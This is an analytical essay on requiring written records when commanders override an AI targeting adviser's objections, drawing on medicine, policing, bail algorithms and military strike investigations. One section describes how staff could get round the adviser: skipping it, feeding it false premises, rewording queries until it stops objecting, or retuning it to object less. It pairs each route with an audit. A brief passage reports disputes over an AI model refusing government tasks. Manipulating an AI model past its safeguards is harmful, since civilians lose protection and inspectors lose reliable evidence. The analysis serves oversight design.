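The reason CENTCOM chose the building matters most for the legal argument. If the commander had only an old "naval compound" label, the main failure was not verifying it. Fresh intelligence about a senior officer would mean that someone had recently studied the site and might have noticed the playground.

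The UN mission had to judge from outside what the Americans were aware of. Its investigators interviewed 73 people for the whole report and studied satellite images, videos and munitions, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). They also wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, Shalev reports. A signed override of a warning about a school would greatly strengthen the mission's finding of recklessness. An entry showing that neither the software nor the staff had raised a doubt would make awareness harder to prove, but would not explain why nobody had looked at a recent picture.

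## What the record deters, wanted and unwanted

Most override records will never reach an inquiry like the one into Minab. If the safeguard prevents harm, it will mostly do so earlier, when a commander orders a new image of the warehouse rather than sign a justification. Having to sign one could also lead a commander to drop a strike that should have gone ahead. Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a rule with military commanders, so the evidence on both effects comes mainly from doctors, police officers, judges and pilots.

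### The cost of an override

Overriding an objection costs the commander some effort, because he or she has to write the justification. Call that effort *e*. There is also a chance *r* that an inspector reviews the record, a chance *q* that the inspector then finds the reasons poor, and a penalty *L* if so, which could be anything from an awkward interview to a lost promotion. The expected cost is

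*e* + *r* × *q* × *L*.

Suppose writing the record takes 1 unit of effort, the penalty is equivalent to 50, and any inspector who opened the file would find the reasons poor. A 1% chance of review then adds an expected penalty of 0.5, which is less than the effort of writing. A 20% chance adds 10. The monthly sample suggested earlier, 60 of 650 overrides, gives each record about a 9% chance of review and adds 4.6.

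A commander acting on a scout's fresh report has to fill in the same form as one who is merely impatient, so a longer form discourages both good and bad overrides. Review can separate the two only if the reviewer can tell sound reasons from poor ones. The table shows how much an override burdens the commander under different reviewers, with the chance of review held at 20%.

| Reviewer | Faults bad overrides | Faults good overrides | Cost of a bad override | Cost of a good override |
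|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 11 | 1 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 10% | 9 | 2 |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| Approves nearly everything | 9% | 0% | 1.9 | 1 |

If the reviewer is guessing, more reviews only make things worse. Doubling the chance of review to 40% raises a commander's expected loss from every override to 11, so commanders with excellent reasons would start dropping strikes too.

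The bottom row comes from New York, where a federal court found the police department's stop-and-frisk programme unconstitutional in 2013 and appointed a monitor. Denerstein (2026), in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*, reports that supervisors reviewing stops in the first half of 2025 judged 1% of them unlawful, while the monitor's team judged 11% unlawful. At those rates, supervisors caught at most one unlawful stop in eleven. A gap remained at the end of the year, when supervisors judged 2% of stops unlawful and the monitor 9%, according to Denerstein (2026), in *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD's Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices*.

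The department's own audit section did much better. It used to pass far more stops than the monitor did, but since working with the monitor's team it has reached similar results. Reviewers can evidently learn to judge reasons, at least when they don't supervise the people who wrote them. A commander's immediate superior is in much the same position as a police sergeant, which is another reason to give override records to outside inspectors.

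A finding also has to have consequences. When the audit section told New York precincts that 305 stops had been unlawful, their commanders did nothing in 97 cases and rejected the finding in 29. They gave instructions in 150 and a mild written note in 21, and formally disciplined someone in only 8. In one part of Brooklyn, headquarters twice called in local commanders over missing paperwork, and the commanders responded mostly with more instruction. By the third meeting, in March 2025, they had begun to discipline repeat offenders, move people out of their posts and disband a team. A check of recent videos found only two encounters without a required form. In January 2026 headquarters called them in again because they had stopped disciplining repeat offenders.

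The model leaves out the form's benefits to commanders, who may reconsider their decisions while filling it out and can later point to good reasons on file. These benefits would offset some of the burden.

### Doctors who had to explain a prescription

The best test of a rule requiring written reasons comes from American primary care, where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for flu and ordinary colds even though the drugs don't help. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 47 practices to different ways of discouraging this, alone or in combination, for 18 months. One of these prompted doctors to justify the prescription in writing.

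A systematic review, *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, describes how the prompt worked in an earlier pilot. The prompt appeared when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for an illness that didn't call for one. It displayed a summary of the treatment guideline, a free-text box for a reason, and a warning that other clinicians would see the answer in the patient's record. If the doctor typed nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the order didn't have to write anything. An override form would work in much the same way, since only a commander who overrides the AI's objection would be asked for a reason.

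The table gives the share of visits at which doctors prescribed antibiotics inappropriately. The trial figures come from MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, and the follow-up figures come from Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017). The follow-up's starting rates differ slightly from the trial's final ones.

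| Group | During the trial | In the year after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% to 13.1% | 14.2% to 11.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% to 5.2% | 6.1% to 10.2% |
| Emails comparing doctors with top performers | 19.9% to 3.7% | 4.8% to 6.3% |

Prescribing fell by about 18 percentage points among doctors who had to justify themselves, but it also fell by 11 points in the control group, so the rule accounts for only about 7 points of the drop. The control practices had received education on the guidelines, and their doctors may have been more careful because they knew they were in a study. The pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows how strong such background effects can be. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% overall, with no significant link to the prompt or to either of the other measures tested. An armed force that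 introduced override records and then saw fewer bad strikes could easily attribute too much of the improvement to the records.

The follow-up study, *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017), looked at the same practices a year after the prompts stopped. The difference between the justification group and the control group had shrunk from 8.1 points to 1.6. The effect of comparing doctors with their colleagues lasted better. According to Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017), the researchers suggested that those doctors had made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image, while the others had relied on the prompt.

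The effect of feedback about colleagues doesn't always last, though. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 31 clinics in Pennsylvania. Prescribing fell from 35.2% to 23.0% with education and monthly feedback, then rose to 28.9% after the feedback stopped, reversing about half of the improvement.

A general who temporarily suspended the override rule during the busiest weeks of a war should therefore not count on commanders to keep up the habit. Inspectors could also try sending commanders a comparison with their peers. It should cover the share of justifications that held up under review, because comparing how often commanders override would push them to obey the adviser.

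We can learn much less from the trial about good overrides. The prompt appeared only for illnesses that antibiotics don't help, and the pilot version left out patients whose other conditions made them exceptions. Nearly every prescription it deterred was therefore one that doctors shouldn't have written. In the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, by contrast, the AI adviser's objections were wrong about three times in four, so overriding them would usually have been right. The trial is good evidence that having to give reasons changes what professionals do, but we can't use it to estimate how many sound strikes a record would deter along with the bad ones.

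### Police officers who had to describe a stop

Police work resembles combat in some ways, since officers carry weapons, work in a hierarchy and decide quickly on partial information. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo studied a change in how New York officers had to explain their stops.

For years the officers had recorded each stop on a form with short fields and tick boxes, including boxes for the reason. They were also supposed to write details in a notebook, but they did not have to hand the notes in. On 5 March 2013 the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their written explanation of each stop and give it to a supervisor after every shift. Lawyers suing the department had asked a court for a very similar reform only one day earlier, so few officers could have expected the order.

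Mummolo looked at about 830,000 stops between 2008 and 2015 in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5% of these stops, a rate that had been steady for years. On the day of the order, the rate jumped by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Officers made about 30 to 120 fewer weapon stops a day, but at first they found about as many weapons. They seem to have given up mostly the stops least likely to produce a weapon.

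This is about the most encouraging result in the field for an override form. It supports adding a free-text box to the commander's form, because officers had already been giving reasons by ticking boxes, and that had not made their stops any more accurate. Fewer stops alone don't explain the improvement, because stops had already fallen sharply in 2012 while the share that produced a weapon barely changed.

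However, the order both required officers to write a proper account and sent that account to a supervisor. Mummolo's interviews suggest that the supervisor mattered more. Several of the six officers interviewed, though not all, thought their bosses were now looking for mistakes. One recalled thinking, "They're really watching us now." The jump came on the first day, before supervisors could have reviewed or punished anyone, so officers' expectations must have been enough to cause it at first. In the model, they acted as though *r* had risen.

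They might soon have stopped believing it if nobody had read the notes. Twelve years later, in 2025, supervisors in the same department found almost no unlawful stops.

The order may also have had drawbacks. Officers recovered fewer weapons in later months and years, though Mummolo couldn't say whether the order had contributed. There was no sign that it had closed the racial gap in how often stops produced evidence. One officer said, "We need to protect ourselves," which could describe either better judgement or a wish to stay out of trouble. Homicides didn't jump after the order, so if the drop in stops harmed the public, the harm wasn't obvious.

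The success rate would also rise if officers left fruitless stops unrecorded. Mummolo found no sign that officers had relabelled failed weapon stops as something else, and considered reporting bias a very unlikely explanation. Still, Denerstein found that officers had filed no report for 29% of the stops audited in 2025. *Simulating Reform* (2026) questions how much really changed in New York after recorded stops fell from nearly 700,000 in 2011 to fewer than 10,000 by 2020. Commanders would find it harder to leave an air strike unrecorded, because the aircraft and munitions records would still show that a bomb had been used.

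Officers also learn within a minute whether a suspect has a weapon, so they can adjust, but a commander may never learn whether there was a school next to the warehouse, especially after calling off the strike.

### Judges and risk scores in Kentucky

Doctors and police officers had to explain themselves to someone, but almost no one checked how Kentucky's judges used their algorithm. It gave them a score predicting whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011 the state also began recommending that judges not demand money bail from anyone with a low or moderate score, though they still could.

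The policy worked at first, but by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the initial benefit had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). The Intercept also reported that judges faced no oversight in how they used the scores and no penalty for ignoring them. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found little effect on incarceration and wide differences between judges. In the model's terms, *r* and *L* were close to zero, so judges risked almost nothing even when they made bad overrides.

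Judges were also more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. The economist Megan Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read the same label as low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black ones. Someone reading one file at a time would probably miss this pattern, since each override might look reasonable on its own. Commanders could likewise accept objections about old imagery in one district and dismiss them in another, and inspectors would have to compare many records to notice.

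A bail hearing, like an urgent strike decision, takes a few minutes, but judges are more independent than any officer. A commander might worry about ignoring a system that the general staff had bought, even without a formal penalty. Kentucky is therefore a better guide to how advice loses influence when nobody follows up than to how fast this would happen in an army.

### An audience whose opinion is known

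In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed psychological research on accountability, the expectation that you may have to justify your decisions to others. They found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think harder and more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be reasonably well informed, want an accurate answer, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about how people decided than about how things turned out.

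People who know what their audience thinks tend to adopt that view, because it's the easiest to defend. If they have already committed themselves, they put their effort into defending what they did.

An override record meets several of these conditions. Commanders would know about the rule in advance, inspectors would have a legitimate reason to ask, and a reviewer who reads the file before learning the outcome would judge the process. But the commander already knows the AI's position, because it has just objected.

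Inspectors, not the AI, review the record, and they may well side with the commander. But the commander may not expect that. The file exists only because the AI objected, and it opens with the objection. If officers hear only about cases where a bomb hit a school after a warning, they will reasonably conclude that inspectors agree with the AI. Inspectors could correct this by telling officers about cases where they upheld an override, and cases where they criticised a commander for giving in to a mistaken objection.

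Much of this research used students and low stakes. Commanders already answer to superiors for nearly everything they do, so an extra audience may matter less to them than it did to people in the laboratory. The point about known views probably still applies, since guessing what a superior wants to hear is common in armies.

### Following the AI to stay out of trouble

A commander might wrongly obey the adviser out of trust or out of self-protection. The two motives need different remedies.

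Automation bias comes mostly from trust in the automation. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer aid. The researchers told those with the aid that it sometimes made mistakes but that their gauges never did. The aid gave six wrong instructions, and students followed almost four of them on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. The aid also failed to announce six other events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

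The students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they can't have followed it because they believed it was infallible. With the aid, they got about 89 of 100 events right over the whole session, compared with 84 without it. An AI adviser might similarly improve an armed force's decisions overall while making commanders' decisions worse when it is wrong.

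Commanders could make both kinds of mistake. They could follow a wrong instruction by cancelling a good strike because of an unfounded objection, or miss an unannounced event by approving a strike next to a school because the adviser hadn't objected. The override rule does nothing to prevent the second mistake, because approving a strike requires no justification when the adviser hasn't objected.

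Accountability reduces automation bias, at least among students. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer of both kinds of mistake when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through flight scenarios in *Automation Bias*, making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

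Commanders are more like the pilots than the students. They have years of training and already know that they'll answer for a disaster, so a new form may add little to their sense of responsibility. Training may be a better way to build it.

Newer work on security decisions also relies mostly on civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little experience were the most prone to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers are similar, a short introductory course might make them more prone to over-rely on AI than either no training or more extensive training would. But participants in the experiment did not have to sign a justification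 or risk their careers.

Following advice more to avoid blame than to be right is usually called defensive. A 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, shows why someone might do it. Members of the public read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing something on a scan. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist's mistake was the same in both cases.

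A commander who overrides an objection could face the same reaction. If the adviser warns of a school and there is one, the public will probably judge the commander more harshly than if no software had been involved. The experiment measured public opinion of radiologists, not radiologists' behavior, and courts martial don't use ordinary juries. But officers read the news and can imagine the headlines if they overrode such a warning.

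Better evidence that blame changes behaviour comes from Kentucky, where judges already had risk scores when recommendations were added in June 2011. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that adding the recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. They should have made little difference if judges cared only about the information, because the judges already had the scores. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low risk.

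Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges because whoever designed it would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it, since judges may also have felt that the state was telling them what to do. Albright cites a similar case at the US immigration agency ICE, where releases fell by 50% after its software stopped recommending them, although the software's predictions changed at the same time.

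The adviser could give a commander cover whether or not it objects. If it objects, the commander can safely cancel the strike and point to the objection. If it doesn't, going ahead is safer than it used to be, because the commander can say that the software raised no concern.

More scrutiny may strengthen the effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive elections, when voters are watching closely. Just before an election, the judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. The rate at which released defendants reoffended or missed court hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not noticeably improve the judges' decisions.

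A commander who is afraid of blame will probably follow objections too often, because a bombed school makes the news and a cancelled strike usually doesn't. Judges face a similar imbalance, since voters see the crimes of people who are released but rarely learn about detainees who would have behaved well if released. Fear of blame could instead push a commander to override objections if a rocket launcher the commander spared later hits a town, but someone would have to connect the two events.

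In the example of 1,000 nominations, commanders who followed all 65 objections would stop 16 flawed strikes and give up 49 sound ones. If they could settle most objections by getting a new image, they would lose far fewer sound strikes, and many of the delayed strikes would still go ahead the next day. But some of the 49 would be against targets that moved or fired in the meantime. Nobody would count these losses unless inspectors looked for them.

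### Making it safer to disagree

One reply is to require reasons for some agreements too. Explaining every agreement would take too long, but the system could randomly select some of the strikes the adviser didn't object to and require a short justification before they go ahead. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, with objections to one target in twenty, about 323 strikes a day would draw no objection. Requiring justifications for one in twenty of those would add about 16 a day to the 17 for overrides. The added justifications would take less than an hour a day to write across the whole force.

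Requesting justifications for a random 5% of unopposed strikes would barely change the difference in effort, since every override would still require one. The requests would be useful for review, because a commander could no longer assume that inspectors won't examine a strike if the AI doesn't object. If the commander's only justification is that the AI raised no concerns, the inspector learns that perhaps nobody else checked the strike.

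The requests wouldn't reach commanders who cancel sound strikes to avoid writing up an override. The staff interviews about declined strikes, suggested earlier, could help if interviewers asked whether anyone had tried to resolve the objection first. Inspectors could treat giving in to an obviously mistaken objection as a fault, though usually a lesser fault than ignoring a correct objection. Some lawyers and aid groups will dislike any rule that lets inspectors criticise an officer for not attacking, and they have a point, because such criticism could become pressure to strike. Inspectors should probably only ask about cancellations, without attaching penalties.

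An armed force could also protect well-reasoned overrides by promising not to discipline commanders for a bad result if their written reasons were honest and sound given what they knew. In the model, this moves inspectors towards the top row of the table, where the only burden of a good override is writing down the reasons. The promise can't bind a criminal court or stop newspapers from blaming a commander, so it would reduce the fear of blame without removing it. It also depends on inspectors who can recognise good reasons. If they behave like the New York supervisors, it will also protect commanders whose reasons were poor.

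In the radiology experiment, participants who learned how often the AI raised false alarms were less inclined to blame the radiologist for disagreeing with it. Every override record should therefore show how often similar objections have turned out to be correct, which would be simple to add. A reader who sees "The adviser warned of a school" will judge the commander more fairly if they also know, for example, that three in four such warnings are mistaken. The commander should see the same figure on the approval screen, since it also bears on the decision.

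The last reply is to have the commander record a provisional decision and the main doubt about the strike before seeing whether the adviser objects. This deals with trust as well as blame, because the commander has to look at the evidence before having any advice to rely on. Inspectors could also see when the adviser changed the commander's mind. The objection added little if the commander had already written that the image looked old, but if a confident commander dropped the strike within seconds of seeing it, fear or habit may have played a part.

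According to Lerner and Tetlock's review, people who have committed to a position tend to defend it. A commander who has written "proceed" may therefore read the objection mainly to find fault with it. Asking for the commander's biggest doubt instead of a verdict should reduce this problem, because the commander would have less to defend.

The first judgement also wouldn't be fully independent, because software has usually shaped the nomination already. At ten seconds each, notes on 340 strikes a day would take just under an hour across the force, which is manageable for planned attacks. A commander with only 90 seconds to authorise an urgent strike could put those ten seconds to better use. The requirement makes most sense for planned strikes near homes, schools and hospitals, where relying on the adviser's lack of objection could do the most harm.

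## How the record can be gamed or ignored

A commander who fears blame may defer to a bad objection, and may also try to keep a good one out of the record. Keeping it out is easiest before the AI adviser has given any advice.

### Not asking

A commander who expects an objection can avoid it by never consulting the adviser. American special operations forces similarly bypassed their human advisers in 2017, when they attacked the Tabqa Dam on the Euphrates in Syria. *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (Waldman and Paradis, 2022) reports that the dam was on a no-strike list and that analysts had concluded any attack there should use only small munitions. The unit dealt directly with a bomber crew, who dropped three 2,000-pound bombs. The strike surprised the operations centre in Qatar that was supposed to direct the air war. The damage was so serious that the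 warring sides agreed to a truce while engineers prevented a flood.

An inspector who matches bombs to advice records would find a strike that has no such record. The system can also prevent many of these omissions by automatically sending every nomination to the adviser.

Staff could still choose what the adviser sees. If they submit the intelligence report about the rocket parts but leave out the three-year-old photograph, the adviser can't object to the photograph's age. The adviser should therefore fetch the imagery from the archive itself and treat a missing image as a possible ground for objection.

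### Asking until the AI agrees

A staff officer might type, "The school next door closed last year, so is there any remaining concern?" The AI adviser could reasonably answer no. If the school never closed, the officer has used a false statement to get a record with no objection, and the commander can later point out that the adviser raised no concern. But the statement stays in the log under the officer's name, and an inspector can check it.

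A more careful officer would test wordings outside the official system. The AI strategy that Hegseth signed in January 2026 sets out a plan to give the Pentagon's three million staff access to leading models through GenAI.mil, at all classification levels (Department of War, 2026, as the Pentagon now calls itself). If one of those models is also the adviser, staff could try different wordings there until one draws no objection, then enter it once in the official system. This would take five attempts on average with the adviser imagined earlier, which objects to a flawed strike four times in five. The override log would show only the last one. The others would be in GenAI.mil's own logs, which nobody may think to compare with the override log.

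The rule that an objection stands until someone supplies new information wouldn't help here, because the official adviser never objected. It would be better if the system, rather than staff, generated the question from the nomination in fixed wording. Staff could add facts in a separate field that requires a source.

Inspectors could also reword strikes that drew no objection in neutral language and submit them to the same model again. Some would draw an objection by chance, so the inspectors would first need to repeat the original wording to see how much the answers vary. If the neutral wording produced many more objections than the original, someone had probably worded the original requests to avoid them. Nobody appears to have published a trial of either measure on a military system.

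### Retuning the adviser

Engineers can make the adviser object less often by raising its threshold, rewriting its standing instructions, retraining it or replacing the model. Fewer objections save commanders time and help officials who have promised faster targeting. This is a more serious problem than a leading question because a single change affects every later strike.

Retuning the adviser will show up in the record if each entry includes the model's version and settings, and the objection rate should also change. Suppose an update cuts the rate from 5% to 3%. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 strikes a day, objections would fall from 17 a day to about 10, a drop that could easily be chance. Over ten days they would fall from 170 to 102, which is more than five times the normal random variation. Even that drop alone wouldn't prove that anyone had retuned the adviser, because the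 fighting might have moved from cities to desert in those ten days.

Running the old and new versions on the same test cases avoids that problem. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the US government, put a version of this idea in a draft contract clause in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), the draft included notice of model changes and simultaneous access to the old and new models. For an override log, the inspector general would need the same notice and access, because the officials who receive them may be the ones who asked for fewer objections.

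The January strategy makes such comparisons more urgent. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wants funding decisions to depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects missions. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. If the override rule were only Pentagon policy, the board could presumably waive it as an obstacle to speed, which is a good reason to put the rule in law.

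### The fight over who controls the model

The strategy also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to the Pentagon's contracts for AI services, which would stop suppliers from forbidding military uses that the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Because of this dispute, President Trump ordered agencies on 27 February to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced the same day that he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

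The Pentagon mainly argued that the government decides how to fight and that a supplier mustn't hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for exceptions to the two restrictions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* likewise argues that a company embedded in military systems can't keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

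Anthropic replied that it based its limits on what its model could do reliably. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't dependable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two courts have since reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also found that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. It also found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version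 before anyone uses it in operations.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different statute. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse certain tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This statute, unlike the one in the California case, didn't require a bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had considered refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and found no sign that the agency thought them malicious.

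Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree.

The dispute was about restrictions and refusals. An adviser that objects to the warehouse strike but still plans it as ordered has neither restricted the commander nor refused the order. An armed force could therefore insist on "any lawful use" and still log every objection.

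The ban on ideology is harder to reconcile with an adviser that objects. Hegseth's strategy forbids models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and calls for benchmarks of objectivity. The age of a photograph is a fact, but how much risk to a school should trigger a warning is a value judgement, whether the threshold is strict or loose. An official who disliked the warnings could call the threshold ideological. A critic quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* asks what objectivity would even mean in recommending targeting priorities.

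GSA's final clause, in force since 19 October, could support either side of such an argument. As described in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and most useful warnings are unsolicited. But it also requires models to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete, as the warehouse objection does.

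*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues that the state should control when a model refuses, which version runs and what the logs contain, so that no supplier can limit the state's choices. This would address the Pentagon's fear of suppliers, but it would give the officials who receive the model's warnings control over the model and the evidence. A reasonable compromise is to let the armed force choose the model's settings while the inspector general keeps the test cases and is told of every change.

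### Stock phrases

When an AI adviser objects, the easiest way for a commander to get past the objection is to enter a meaningless reason for overriding it. Hospitals have decades of experience with this problem, because prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations and often asks for a reason when they override a warning.

Doctors override a great many of these alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found rates between 49% and 96% in the studies they reviewed. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts, of which doctors overrode 53%. Reviewers then judged a sample of the overrides, with very different results for two kinds of alert:

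| Alert | Doctors overrode | Reviewers judged the override appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78% | 12% |

An inspector who compared only the override rates would have thought that doctors handled the two kinds equally well.

Doctors at one hospital often entered uninformative reasons for overriding drug allergy alerts. *Characteristics and Consequences of Drug Allergy Alert Overrides* (Hsieh et al., 2004) found that they overrode 80% of the alerts and gave "Aware/Will monitor" as the reason 55% of the time, which is roughly the medical version of "I have considered the risk and accept it". Some patients later reacted to the drug, but the researchers judged even those overrides clinically justified. A sound decision can therefore be recorded with an uninformative reason, so an inspector has to look at the case as well as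 the text.

As a remedy, hospitals have tried making overrides harder. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) reports a trial of an almost unavoidable block on prescribing a blood thinner together with a certain antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A commander under attack could face a similar delay, so the override form should require a reason without giving anyone the power to block the order.

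When commanders copy their reasons for overrides from earlier records, software can find the identical text in seconds. A commander could avoid this by asking a chatbot to reword "military necessity" in many ways. A reason that cites a specific piece of evidence, such as a scout's message at 07:20, is harder to fake because an inspector can look for the message.

### When every strike is urgent

A commander who has no time for the form can fill it in afterwards. This exception is necessary, but it gives commanders a reason to call ordinary strikes urgent. American forces in Syria had a similar exception, and it seems to have become their normal practice.

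Waldman and Paradis explain that, unlike planned strikes and the faster "dynamic" strikes on unexpected targets, a self-defence strike can skip the targeting process altogether because troops are in immediate danger.

*Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites several investigations of civilian deaths, including a December 2021 New York Times report on Talon Anvil, a secret American strike unit in Syria. The Times found that the unit had used self-defence rules to strike quickly and avoid vetting. One Air Force officer told the newspaper that by late 2018 self-defence accounted for about 80% of American strike missions.

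The loophole lay partly in the definition of self-defence. The military's targeting manual had treated a threat to allied forces as a reason for a dynamic strike, which still gets some vetting. But special operators in Syria called a strike self-defence when their local partners asked for help, even if no Americans were in danger. This got the partners air support quickly and let the operators avoid the paperwork.

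The exception also left less evidence. According to Waldman and Paradis, the research organisation RAND found that the team counting civilian casualties received much less video of self-defence strikes than of planned ones. Larry Lewis told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties was ten times higher in Syria than in Afghanistan. The self-defence rules can't explain the whole difference, because the two wars differed in many other ways, including how many American troops were on the ground to check reports.

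Some claims of self-defence were plainly genuine. In 2018 about 40 American special operators near Deir al-Zour held off 500 attackers, including Russian mercenaries, with the help of air strikes. The orders for the strikes apparently went through the operations centre in Qatar, so even in a desperate fight there was time to tell someone else.

An override system should separate the two kinds of claim. The form for an urgent strike could have fields for who was in danger, who reported it and how many seconds the commander had. Reviewers could then check the answers against radio recordings and aircraft data.

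### Baghuz

A complete record helps only if someone acts on it. On 18 March 2019 American aircraft bombed a crowd at Baghuz, the Islamic State's last piece of territory in Syria. Fighters from the Syrian Democratic Forces, America's local partner, had reported that they were under attack and that no civilians were in the area. An American ground commander called in the strike as self-defence.

Staff in Qatar were watching live drone video that showed women and children. At first they didn't know who had dropped the bombs. One of them was so troubled that he filed a formal report of possible war crimes. An analyst from the Pentagon inspector general's office later found only two people with weapons in the crowd.

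Within a day or so the military had video, witnesses and a written complaint, but little came of them. According to the Times, the unit that had ordered the strike assessed it and found it lawful, and Air Force investigators told the legal officer who had reported the strike that they would probably not look into it. He then went to the Pentagon inspector general, whose staff began an inquiry. The Times reported that the findings stalled and that officials removed any mention of the strike. In May 2021 the inspector general's office published a report concluding that CENTCOM had followed its procedures for strikes and for reporting casualties. The legal officer also wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The public learned of the strike only in November 2021, when the Times reported it.

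Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett, and the Pentagon released a summary in May 2022. Garrett concluded that the ground commander had not broken the law of war or the rules of engagement, and had not deliberately or recklessly caused civilian deaths, but had relied on information that turned out to be partly wrong. He counted 56 dead and classed 52 of them, including one child, as fighters and four as civilians. Waldman and Paradis, writing three months earlier and relying on press reports, had put the toll at more than 60 women and children. Garrett also found that several levels of command had delayed the case by failing to follow reporting policy, but he found no malicious intent to conceal it, and nobody was disciplined.

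Nobody can now say with much confidence how many civilians died, partly because coalition forces bulldozed the site, as the Times reported. A faster investigation might have established the number. If Garrett was right about the commander, the delay also left an officer under suspicion for three years.

Pentagon files on alleged civilian harm in 1,311 air strikes show a similar pattern. Responsible Statecraft (2021) notes that military reviewers found no wrongdoing and looked instead for ways to improve the process. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the Baghuz evidence, but the main problem was that superiors can avoid an embarrassing finding by leaving a file unread, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to notice.

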